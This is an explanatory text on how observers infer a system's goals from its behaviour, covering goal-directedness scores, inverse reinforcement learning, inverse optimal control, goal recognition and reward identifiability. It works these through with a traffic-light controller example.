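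The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another, a device was the better explanation until the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, which made an agent almost certain. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but "stay close to the wall" was not among the four goals considered.

Some systems are borderline cases. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The one-line junction controller is borderline for the same reason. Their example at the other extreme is a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On its own, the network only reacts to the current position. The six-word description "it wants to win at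 Go" is far shorter than the rule the network follows, which is an enormous list of numbers.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is, rather than sorting systems into two categories. On this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a given utility function to the extent that assuming it maximises that function helps to predict its actions.

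The assumption has to allow for imperfect systems. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything more. When each decision stands alone, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β expresses competence: at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The score is the best result that any β can achieve in

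average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. The second term subtracts what pure guessing would achieve. When there are many decisions, the score adds up over all of them.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts that rate, and the first term averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because β may be negative and so consistent avoidance also counts as goal-directed.

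Suppose that at half of the junction controller's decisions, eight cars are waiting on the main road and three on the side street, and at the other half, four are waiting on the main road and nine on the side street. A controller that always serves the longer queue scores 0.69 for the all-cars goal. It scores only about 0.05 for the main-road goal, because no single β fits a controller that serves the main road in the first situation and the side street in the second.

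If the observer has no particular goal in mind, a computer can search a large family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must walk along a cliff to a goal square while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In one experiment, they made some of the agent's moves random. When one move in ten was random, the agent scored 2.4 for its true goal, and the search found a goal that scored 26.1. With five in ten, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with nine in ten, both were below 0.1.

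In the other experiment, the agent acted optimally, but the researchers made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. Its score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. When many ways of behaving would achieve a goal, achieving it is weak evidence that the system was pursuing it. The search still found goals that scored between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described that behavior better.

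The first experiment suggests that an agent can score low while plainly trying to reach its goal, a problem that MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss. An agent that acted optimally scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, so making one move in ten at random apparently removes most of the score. A likely reason is that the formula treats serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones, while an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as to take a harmless detour. A low score may therefore mean that the system makes a different kind of mistake from the kind the formula models.

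The score also depends on which situations arise. While roadworks kept the side street empty, the shopkeeper's controller, which always serves the main road, would have scored 0.69 for the all-cars goal. Once the street reopens and the two situations above become equally common, it scores zero for that goal, although nothing inside it has changed. To compute the score, the observer must also be able to try other policies in the same surroundings or in a simulator, so a log alone is not enough.

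### Thermostats, lookup tables and missing cheese

An observer could count any system as pursuing a goal by supposing that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues concede that every policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions. They avoid this by defining utility only over outcomes, such as squares reached or cars released. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals.

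That does not exclude a thermostat, which gets the highest score available to it for keeping a room near the set temperature. It also does not exclude a lookup table into which an engineer has copied the right light for every pair of queues. Many people would say that neither wants anything.

MacDermott and colleagues can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that simple systems have few chances to show it. A choice between two actions can add at most 0.69 to a system's score, while a choice among 36, such as the one made by the controller that also sets lane markings, can add up to 3.58. This reply is only partly convincing, because scores accumulate over decisions, and a thermostat makes enough of them in a winter to reach a high total.

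A better reply is that a rule denying goals to lookup tables would exclude too much. After training, a network that reacts only to its current input, such as AlphaGo's, could in principle be written out as a table. If a network controlled the traffic lights at a junction, its table would produce the same signals, so only someone who thinks of a goal as an inner state has a reason to treat the two differently.

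*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues (2023), offers a stricter test, which counts a system as an agent if it adapts when the workings of its environment change, as a copied table would not. MacDermott and colleagues object that this test can give opposite results for the same system, depending on which variables the analyst labels as the environment's workings. The test would also exclude a trained controller that can no longer learn, unless the analyst counts retraining as part of the system.

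Rajcic and Søgaard criticize the score using several odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The same is true of a stone that cannot move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. The formula gives zero in all these cases, provided that no action changes the utility. Zero is sensible if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because a mouse in an empty maze may well want cheese but its movements cannot show it.

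Their complaint that the score does not separate wanting something from being able to get it is harder to dismiss. A junction controller with a broken detector may score badly for the all-cars goal even though it does the best it can with the counts it receives. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by measuring a system's abilities, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found goal-directedness in language models to be measurably different from performance. It also proposes judging a system's actions against the system's own internal beliefs as well as the facts. For the controller, this would mean also judging its actions against the counts it received.

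Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can see each other's choices. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. City traffic has the same difficulty, because cars leaving one junction arrive at the next, where another controller may be adapting to them. An observer can treat the neighbouring controllers as fixed parts of the surroundings, but the score is then only as accurate as that assumption.

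For Rajcic and Søgaard, such a score describes only the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, though they would accept it as a useful tool if its users state their assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this dependence on the observer's model as an advantage because the measure makes the interpretation explicit, so observers who compute different scores can see which assumption they disagree on. It also accepts that a good result, like one from Afriat's test, shows only that the behaviour comes close to maximising some objective, which may not be the system's own. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found.

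## How is a goal worked out from a record of actions?

Afriat's theorem can show that some goal fits a record of separate choices, but an observer usually wants to know which goal. Most controllers also make choices that affect later ones. For example, a green light now changes the queues for several minutes. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses both problems. It starts with a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward function is missing, and computes the reward functions under which the observed actions would be good choices.

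The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances and of its sensory inputs, along with a model of its environment. Much of the later work aimed to copy skilled people. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Arora and Doshi (2021) describe a project in which researchers inferred how an expert helicopter pilot weighed 24 features of a flight, then trained a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. Researchers in other projects were closer to outside observers. One group predicted taxi routes, and another worked out how to slip past a patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences.

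### Solving for the reward

In the simplest version of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000, the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the reward depends only on the state. The unknown is then a list R with one number for each state. If the policy is optimal, the agent cannot do better in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives this condition as

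(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative action a. P₁ is a table of the probabilities that the agent's usual action leads from each state to each other state, Pₐ is the same table for the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ adds up the discounted rewards that follow from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. Multiplying the result by P₁ − Pₐ compares where the usual action leads with where the alternative leads.

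Suppose a controller always gives the main road a green light, and the observer's description of the state records only whether the side street is clear or blocked. A green light for the main road leaves the side street blocked at the next step, and one for the side street leaves it clear. Let C be the reward for a clear street, B the reward for a blocked one, and γ = 0.5. Under the controller's policy, starting with a blocked street is worth B + B/2 + B/4 + … = 2B. Starting with a clear street is worth C + B, because the street is blocked from the next step onwards. The usual action leads to the blocked street and the alternative to the clear one, so the condition is 2B ≥ C + B, which simplifies to B ≥ C.

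Every reward function that fits this behaviour therefore gives a blocked side street at least as much reward as a clear one, as the shopkeeper suspected. But the state description leaves out the main road. If it included the main-road queue, a reward for keeping that queue short could explain the same lights, with the blocked street as a side effect. So the observer must know the policy and the transition probabilities, and must also include in the state description whatever the agent might be pursuing.

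The condition usually leaves many possible rewards, always including zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell choose among them with two rules of thumb. They prefer rewards that make the agent's usual action better than the next best one by the widest margin, within a fixed limit on the size of any reward, and they penalise large rewards so that most states get none. Linear programming finds the best compromise. In the example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, it gives the blocked street 1 and the clear street −1, unless the penalty is so heavy that both get zero. The rules of thumb are not evidence about the agent, whose actual reward might barely distinguish between the two actions.

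An observer who has a record of only some of the agent's behaviour, not its whole policy, also needs a simulator. The observer chooses features, such as the length of each queue, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then searches for weights under which the observed agent outscores a randomly chosen policy by as much as possible. It trains a new agent to maximise that reward, adds the new agent's policy to a list with the random one, and searches for new weights under which the observed agent outscores every policy on the list. After many rounds, the observed agent should score about as well as the best policy on the list.

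### Allowing for mistakes

If the observer assumes that the agent is always optimal, a single slip can rule out its true goal. One green light for the shorter queue, in a log of thousands of decisions, would eliminate the all-cars goal. Most researchers therefore assume noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

probability of an action = exp(β × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

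MacDermott and colleagues used this formula to score goal-directedness, and β again represents the agent's competence. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards.

There is a principled argument for the exponential form. If an observer knows only an agent's average reward, many patterns of choice could have produced it, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the most random of them has exactly this form. Using it therefore adds no further assumption about how the agent chooses, though a particular machine may not choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, common in marketing research, in which the chooser always takes the option it estimates to be best, but its estimates contain random errors. This seems a better description of a controller that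 reliably picks whichever queue it measures as longer but has inaccurate detectors.

### Two goals and three green lights

With β = 1, an observer at the junction can calculate the probability of each light under the all-cars goal and under the main-road goal. Suppose there are 3 cars on the main road and 4 on the side street. Under the all-cars goal, a green light for the main road is worth 3 and one for the side street is worth 4, so the main road gets the green with probability e³/(e³ + e⁴) = 0.27. Under the main-road goal, a green light for the side street is worth 0, so the main road gets the green with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95.

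| Main-road queue | Side-street queue | Green light given to | Probability, all-cars goal | Probability, main-road goal | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | main road | 0.9997 | 0.99995 | neither |
| 3 | 4 | main road | 0.27 | 0.95 | main-road goal, 3.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 4 | side street | 0.73 | 0.05 | all-cars goal, 15 to 1 |
| 4 | 9 | main road | 0.007 | 0.98 | main-road goal, 147 to 1 |

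With several observations, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio for each one. If the main road gets the green three times with queues of 3 and 4, the odds in favour of the main-road goal rise by a factor of 3.54 × 3.54 × 3.54, or about 44. An observer who started with even odds would then give that goal a probability of about 98%. With queues of 10 and 2, the main road would have to get about 13,000 greens to raise the odds by the same factor. A single green with queues of 4 and 9 raises them by more than three times that factor.

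The odds of 44 to 1 depend on treating each green light as a separate piece of evidence. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities because they assume that the agent's policy doesn't change over time and depends only on the current state. But many trained networks, once deployed, always respond to the same input in the same way. If such a network has the all-cars goal but has learned the wrong response to queues of 3 and 4, it will repeat the error every time those queues occur. The second and third green lights then add no evidence, and the odds should stay at 3.5 to 1. Mistakes in three different situations would be stronger evidence, though even these could come from one flaw in training.

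The agent's sensory inputs, the second item on Russell's list, also matter. Suppose the controller has the all-cars goal, but its side-street detector is stuck at zero. It will give the main road the green light with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95, the same as under the main-road goal. An observer who counts cars from the pavement and has no log of the detector's output would become more and more confident of the wrong goal.

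### How good a chooser is it?

The observer also has to pick a value for β, and the result is sensitive to it. The same three green lights favour the main-road goal by about 10 to 1 if β is 0.5, and by nearly 600 to 1 if β is 2.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much a wrong value of β matters. They simulated people who gave a robot demonstrations, compared pairs of routes, or pressed a stop button, in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. One version of the robot assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from a short calibration, in which the simulated person responded five times to each of four known reward functions. The researchers measured how much true reward each version would lose by acting on the reward it had inferred. When the simulated people made many mistakes,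 the calibrated robot did much better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as a robot that knew the true β.

Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If an agent makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under its true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. An observer who overrates the agent therefore becomes confident that it has some other goal, under which the mistake looks deliberate. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. An observer of machines could also calibrate β as they did, by training a similar controller on a known reward and counting its mistakes, provided that the two controllers tend to make similar mistakes.

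A single β may not suit a whole log. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with human ratings of AI output, lets β vary between observations according to how reliable each is likely to be. At the junction, β could be lower when heavy rain interferes with the detectors. But some errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) models several of these, including an agent that considers only its immediate reward. A controller with that flaw might keep a side street waiting too long without being biased against it, because it ignores the queue it is creating. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β still improved the inference when the errors were systematic, even though the noisy-choice formula misdescribes such errors.

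### From two goals to all of them

The junction calculation compares only two goals. Ramachandran and Amir apply the same rule to every possible reward function at once. Before seeing any actions, the observer assigns each reward function a probability, called a prior. It might treat all rewards up to some limit as equally likely, or favour functions that reward only a few states. The observer then assumes noisy choice to calculate the probability of the record under each function, and combines this with the prior using Bayes' rule.

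There are far too many reward functions to list, so a computer samples them. It starts from a random function, makes a small change to one state's reward, and checks whether the change alters the best policy. If it does, the computer works out the new best policy, usually in a few steps because little has changed. It then accepts or rejects the change at random, with the odds set so that over a long run it visits functions in proportion to their probability. If half of the many functions it collects reward clearing the side street and half don't, the observer learns that the record doesn't settle the question, which a single best answer would have hidden.

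Ng and Russell's method is a special case of the Bayesian one. It finds the single most probable reward function when the observer knows the whole policy, the agent makes no mistakes, and the prior favours rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using imperfect agents that had either stopped learning slightly too early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The average of the Bayesian samples came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's method did. The observer must still supply the transition probabilities, a prior and a value of β.

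### What does a valve minimise?

Some industrial controllers are simple enough that an observer can work out their goals exactly. A linear controller adjusts a pump, valve or heater in proportion to the deviations it measures. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding every cost function for which a given linear control law is optimal. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and his costs added up squared deviations and squared control efforts.

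Suppose x is how far the water in a tank stands above its target level, and the controller changes the level at a rate u = −kx. The penalty at each moment is qx² + ru², where q is the weight on being off target and r is the weight on moving water. The best value of k for this tank is √(q/r), so an observer who measures k can calculate q/r = k². A controller with k = 2 behaves as if a squared unit of level error were penalized four times as heavily as a squared unit of flow. Multiplying both weights by ten would give the same controller, so an observer can work out only their ratio from the record.

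The calculation can also show that no such cost fits. In a chemical reactor where heat speeds up the reaction, a temperature error x grows by itself and changes at a rate x + u. A controller with u = −kx brings the temperature back whenever k is above 1, and here q/r = k² − 2k. With k = 3 the ratio is 3. With k = 1.5 it is −0.75, so the cost would have to reward temperature errors. This controller still corrects the temperature, but it is not the best one for any cost of this form that penalises errors. Kalman showed that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its "return difference", a measure of what the feedback loop does to a signal, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency, which means that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance.

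This test is demanding only if the observer restricts which costs are allowed. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) allows costs that also include the product of the deviation and the control effort, and proves, for systems that act in discrete time steps, that every stabilising linear controller is then optimal for some cost. In the reactor, for example, the cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero whenever u = −1.5x, so it penalises only departures from the rule the controller already follows, which amounts to saying that the system wants to do exactly what it does.

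In these examples, the observer has to know how the plant responds to the controller, because k means one thing for the tank and another for the reactor. The observer still needs this knowledge in recent work. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers with a deadline, whose goal combines separate penalties for deviations along the way, deviations at the end, and control effort. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows the plant's dynamics and how the controller responds to every deviation at every moment. Most earlier studies also fixed the penalty on control effort in advance, but Cao and colleagues show that the observer can recover it if the other two penalties are known. The answer is unique if and only if no control input's response is a fixed combination of the others' throughout the period. If two pumps always act in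 proportion, for example, the observer can't tell from the record how the controller weighs one pump's effort against the other's.

### Recognising a destination

Goal recognition is the task of working out which of a short list of possible goals an agent is pursuing, preferably before it gets there. Some researchers do this with planning software, which finds the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) run a planner twice for each candidate goal, once requiring the plan to include the observed actions and once requiring it not to. If the second plan is much less efficient than the first, the observed actions are evidence for that goal.

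Suppose an observer sees a warehouse robot go through the east door. The robot could reach the loading bay in 10 steps through that door or 14 by another route, and the charging point in 12 steps through the door or 8 by another route. If d is the number of steps that using the door saves, the noisy-choice formula gives the probability that the robot uses it as 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). With β = 1, this is 0.98 if the goal is the loading bay, where d is 4, and 0.02 if it is the charging point, where d is −4. The robot is therefore about 55 times as likely to use the door if it is heading for the loading bay. The observer doesn't need to see every step, because the planner works out the missing ones.

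Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions have predictable effects and that both agent and observer have complete information. Someone also has to write down what each action does in a form the planner can use. A warehouse may come close to these conditions, but traffic doesn't, since nobody knows how many cars will arrive next.

Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hand-written description with training. Before watching the agent, the observer trains a separate system for each candidate goal to learn the value of every action in every state. When the agent acts, the observer checks which system's values best match the agent's choices. One measure they use, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the junction calculation in another form. It sums the negative logarithm of each observed action's probability under the goal. Three green lights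 for the main road with queues of 3 and 4 give a total of 3.94 for the all-cars goal and 0.15 for the main-road goal. The difference, 3.79, is the natural logarithm of 44.

The method needs a list of goals and somewhere to practise them. Amado and colleagues stored the learned values in tables, which suits small problems. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) uses neural networks instead, so it can handle continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. It reports better results on such problems than earlier methods, using much less computing and memory. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) addresses the need for a fixed list. Its observer adapts what it has learned about earlier goals when a new one appears during a navigation task.

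A poor match may also mean that the observer has the right goal but the wrong idea of what the agent knows or can do. In *Beyond Goal Recognition*, Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025) train a separate set of values for each combination of goal, preferences, beliefs and ability. To represent an agent with incomplete knowledge, they make two different objects look identical to it during training. For ability, they use the Elo formula from chess ratings, so that an agent rated equal to a task's difficulty succeeds half the time and one rated 400 points higher succeeds 91% of the time. They found that recognising these attributes could improve recognition of the goal. An observer at the junction could likewise represent the broken detector as a controller with the all-cars goal and no information about the side street. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and the observer can't select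 one it never trained for.

### An observer that learns from other agents

All these methods require the observer to state in advance how an agent turns its goal into actions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a network, ToMnet, that learns this from examples instead. One part of it condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers. A second part does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A third part combines both lists to predict the agent's next move, or which objects it will collect. ToMnet receives the full state of a small grid world and every action, but not the agents' rewards, policies or internal parameters.

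ToMnet's prior comes from the agents it was trained on. In the first experiment, each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right or stay) with its own fixed probabilities, and the researchers trained different copies of ToMnet on different populations of 1,000 agents. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single action, while in another, most agents spread their choices widely. By Bayes' rule, after an agent moves left once, the probability that it will move left next time is 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. ToMnet learned to approximate this inference without being given the formula.

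In later experiments, ToMnet inferred which objects agents were after from only a few episodes. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to recognise that someone who didn't see an object being moved will look for it in the old place. This is useful for observing machines with limited sensors, because it helps distinguish a strange goal from a false belief. But ToMnet learned to predict beliefs explicitly using agents that the researchers had built with an extra output estimating where the objects were, which few silent systems have.

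The main requirement is many agents that resemble the one being observed. A city could train thousands of junction controllers in a simulator on different rewards, then train a network to tell them apart by how they switch their lights. But if none of those controllers had trained with an empty side street, the network would probably misclassify the shopkeeper's controller as one rewarded for main-road cars.

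### Working back from what is left behind

Often there is no record of actions, and the observer has only their physical effects. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) describe someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor takes care not to knock it down, because nobody would build one without wanting it. In another example, a robot finds an unbroken vase in a room where Alice has been living. She would have broken the vase if she wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care, so its condition is evidence that she wants it intact. The carpet would look the same whatever she thought of carpets, so the robot learns nothing about that preference.

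An earlier paper, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, introduced an algorithm that turns this into a calculation. Called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, it considers every history that could have led to the present state, works out how probable each would be under a candidate reward, and adds up the results. At the junction, suppose that both roads start empty, and that 3 cars join the main road and 4 join the side street before each of three decisions. An observer arrives after the third and finds the main road empty and 4 cars in the side street. Only two histories lead there:

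| Green lights, in order | Probability, all-cars goal | Probability, main-road goal |
|---|---|---|
| main, side, main | 0.235 | 0.0451 |
| side, side, main | 0.087 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.322 | 0.0452 |

With β = 1, the queues favour the all-cars goal by about 7 to 1, even though the observer saw none of the lights. To calculate this, the observer had to know when the roads were last empty and how many cars arrived. The shopkeeper, who sees forty cars in her street after a football match, can't do the same calculation because she doesn't know either of these things.

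Adding up every possible history is feasible only in tiny problems, so Lindner and Shah developed a version that samples histories instead. One network predicts which action led to the present state, another predicts the state before that, and alternating between them produces a plausible past. The algorithm also simulates how an agent would behave under the current reward estimate. It then raises the reward for features that are common in the reconstructed past, lowers it for features that are common in the simulated behaviour, and repeats the process until the two match.

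Lindner and Shah tested their algorithm on simulated robots. It inferred a reward from a single snapshot of a robot moving forwards. A new robot trained on that reward also moved forwards, though not as well as one trained on the true reward. The snapshot included the speeds of the robot's joints, which made the task easier. Another snapshot showed a robot called the Cheetah balancing on its front leg. The algorithm learned to imitate this roughly, but the robot's head sometimes touched the ground. Lindner and Shah judged the balancing by watching videos, because nobody had a reward function for it. The algorithm had a simulator of the robot's world, and it learned to guess what happened before a snapshot by training on a robot's random movements. They doubt that such simple training would be enough in much larger environments or on real robots.

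Many people and machines may have shaped a real scene, and inferring preferences from their combined effects is still an open problem. Damage is harder to interpret than construction, because a network can fail without anyone wanting it to, while a house of cards almost never comes together by accident.

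## Why can several goals explain the same actions?

Methods that infer a goal from a record of actions often find several that fit, and a longer record may not reduce the number. A goal is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Goals are usually not identifiable from actions alone, because different goals can lead to exactly the same actions. The observer must also assume how competent the system is and what it believes about its surroundings, and a wrong assumption about either can make a wrong goal fit the actions perfectly.

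### Rewards that call for the same actions

A reward that is the same at every step whatever happens, whether 0 or 5, is consistent with any record of actions. Adding a constant to any other reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which policy is best.

A less obvious change gives a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back later. Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state s. Whenever the system moves from s to s′, add to its reward

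γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, a blocked side street has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of zero. The controller gets an extra 5 when it blocks the street and loses 10 at the next step. Because the next step counts half as much, the loss cancels the bonus. Over a long run, all the bonuses and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the controller cannot change, so the best policy stays the same.

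This operation, known as potential shaping, can turn one sensible goal into another. In the all-cars goal, the controller earns one point per car released. If the potential is the total number of cars waiting and γ is 0.5, that reward becomes a penalty of half a point per car left behind and a bonus of half a point per new arrival, which the controller cannot influence. If 4 cars are waiting on the main road and 9 on the side street, and 2 more are about to arrive, a green light for the side street scores 9 under the first reward and 9 + 0.5 × 6 − 13 = −1 under the second. An observer therefore cannot tell from the lights whether the controller wants to release cars or to avoid leaving them waiting.

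Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much of the reward function remains undetermined when the observer knows the whole policy and the system follows the noisy-choice formula. Suppose each of the two queues at the junction can hold from 0 to 10 cars, which makes 121 states. With two actions in each state, the reward function has 242 numbers. The policy supplies only 121, because in each state the probability of one light determines the probability of the other. Whatever long-run values the observer assigns to the 121 states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

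*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data of various kinds.

| Unlimited data on | What stays open |
|---|---|
| the best actions in every state | every reward with the same best actions |
| a noisy chooser's probabilities in every state | shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
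| a noisy chooser's actual behaviour | the same, plus the reward for anything it can never reach |
| a noisy judge's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | only the reward for impossible events |

The comparisons in the last row would remove almost all the ambiguity, but a silent system cannot say which of two episodes it prefers. The table also implies that a system that makes mistakes reveals more about its goal than a perfect one. With 3 cars on the main road and 4 on the side street, a perfect controller with the all-cars goal always gives the side street the green light, as it would if a side-street car were worth ten main-road cars. A noisy controller with the all-cars goal and β = 1 gives the side street the green light 73% of the time. An observer can calculate from this rate that the two lights differ in value by exactly one, but only if the observer knows β, because doubling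 every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, also notes this equivalence.

The more dangerous ambiguity is in how reward is divided among outcomes. Suppose a green light for the side street leads equally often to free-flowing traffic and to a jam at the next junction. One reward function gives 10 for free flow and 0 for a jam, and another does the reverse. Both make the green light worth 5 on average, so both predict the same behaviour. If the city widens the next junction and the jams stop, the same light is worth 10 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, a reward inferred from the old behaviour may be wrong by any amount wherever the effects of actions have changed.

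An operator who only wants to predict what the lights will do in familiar traffic can ignore this ambiguity, because every reward that fits gives the same prediction. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that econometricians face the same identification problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Economists often can't ignore it. For example, one group wanted to predict the effect of cutting Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied little in the past, so the researchers had to estimate what car owners wanted and simulate how they would respond.

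### A competent system or a perverse one

The goal an observer infers also depends on how competent they assume the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

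The controller that gives green to the longer queue may want to release cars and be good at it. It may instead want to release as few cars as possible and always pick the worst action for that purpose. Or it may have no preference and simply follow a rule. The noisy-choice formula cannot separate the first two explanations, because it depends only on β multiplied by the value of each action. With queues of 3 and 4, values of 3 and 4 with β = 1 give the side street the green light 73% of the time, and so do values of −3 and −4 with β = −1. Watching the controller at other junctions wouldn't help, because the two explanations predict the same choices everywhere.

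Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong answers, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. The explanation with no preference is hardly longer than the policy, since it just adds a reward of zero. The perverse explanation needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one. For a human, the two argue, the sensible explanation is much longer than the policy, because it must also specify which of the person's many quirks are mistakes.

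One objection to the argument about length is that the explanation with no preference has to contain the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy may itself be a goal and a method of pursuing it, as with AlphaGo's network. Another is that the argument would also seem to count against physics, where one can always replace simple laws with a list of everything that happens. But these objections don't rule out the perverse explanation, because its two minus signs add too little length to justify much confidence in rejecting it.

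Training gives a better reason to reject the perverse explanation. It adjusts a controller towards higher scores, and it is hard to see how this would produce a system that aims for low scores and reliably fails to get them. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions such as competence "normative" because nobody can deduce them from observed behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. For a machine, training records can support the assumption of competence, but only for conditions like those in training. The shopkeeper's controller was competent at a simulated junction with an empty side street, which is weak evidence that it is competent at hers.

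The sensible and perverse explanations lead to the same predictions about the existing controller, but the choice between them matters if someone wants to improve the system. If an engineer kept the goal but replaced the planner with one that really pursued it, the new controller would release more cars under the sensible explanation and bring traffic to a halt under the perverse one.

### A strange goal or a false belief

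Even a competent system can act on wrong information. Suppose the controller's goal is to release as many cars as possible, but a faulty sensor halves the side-street count. With 3 cars on the main road and 4 on the side street, it receives counts of 3 and 2, so it favours the main road. The table gives the probability that the main road gets the green light, with β = 1.

| Main-road queue | Side-street queue | All-cars goal, working sensor | All-cars goal, faulty sensor | Main-road goal |
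|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Three green lights for the main road with queues of 3 and 4 favoured the main-road goal by 44 to 1 when the observer assumed a working sensor. The same three lights favour the main-road goal by only about 2 to 1 over the all-cars goal with the faulty sensor. One green light for the side street with queues of 2 and 9 would then favour the faulty-sensor explanation by nearly 8 to 1.

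But a controller with a perfect sensor and a different goal, valuing each side-street car at half a main-road car, would have the same probabilities as the faulty one in every row and for every other pair of queues. Suppose the observer keeps 4 cars on the main road and finds that the controller starts to favour the side street once more than 8 cars are waiting there. An observer who knows that the controller values all cars equally can conclude that it is counting only half of the side-street cars, while one who knows that the sensor works can conclude that it values those cars at half. The observer cannot tell which is true from the lights alone, but can find out from the sensor's log.

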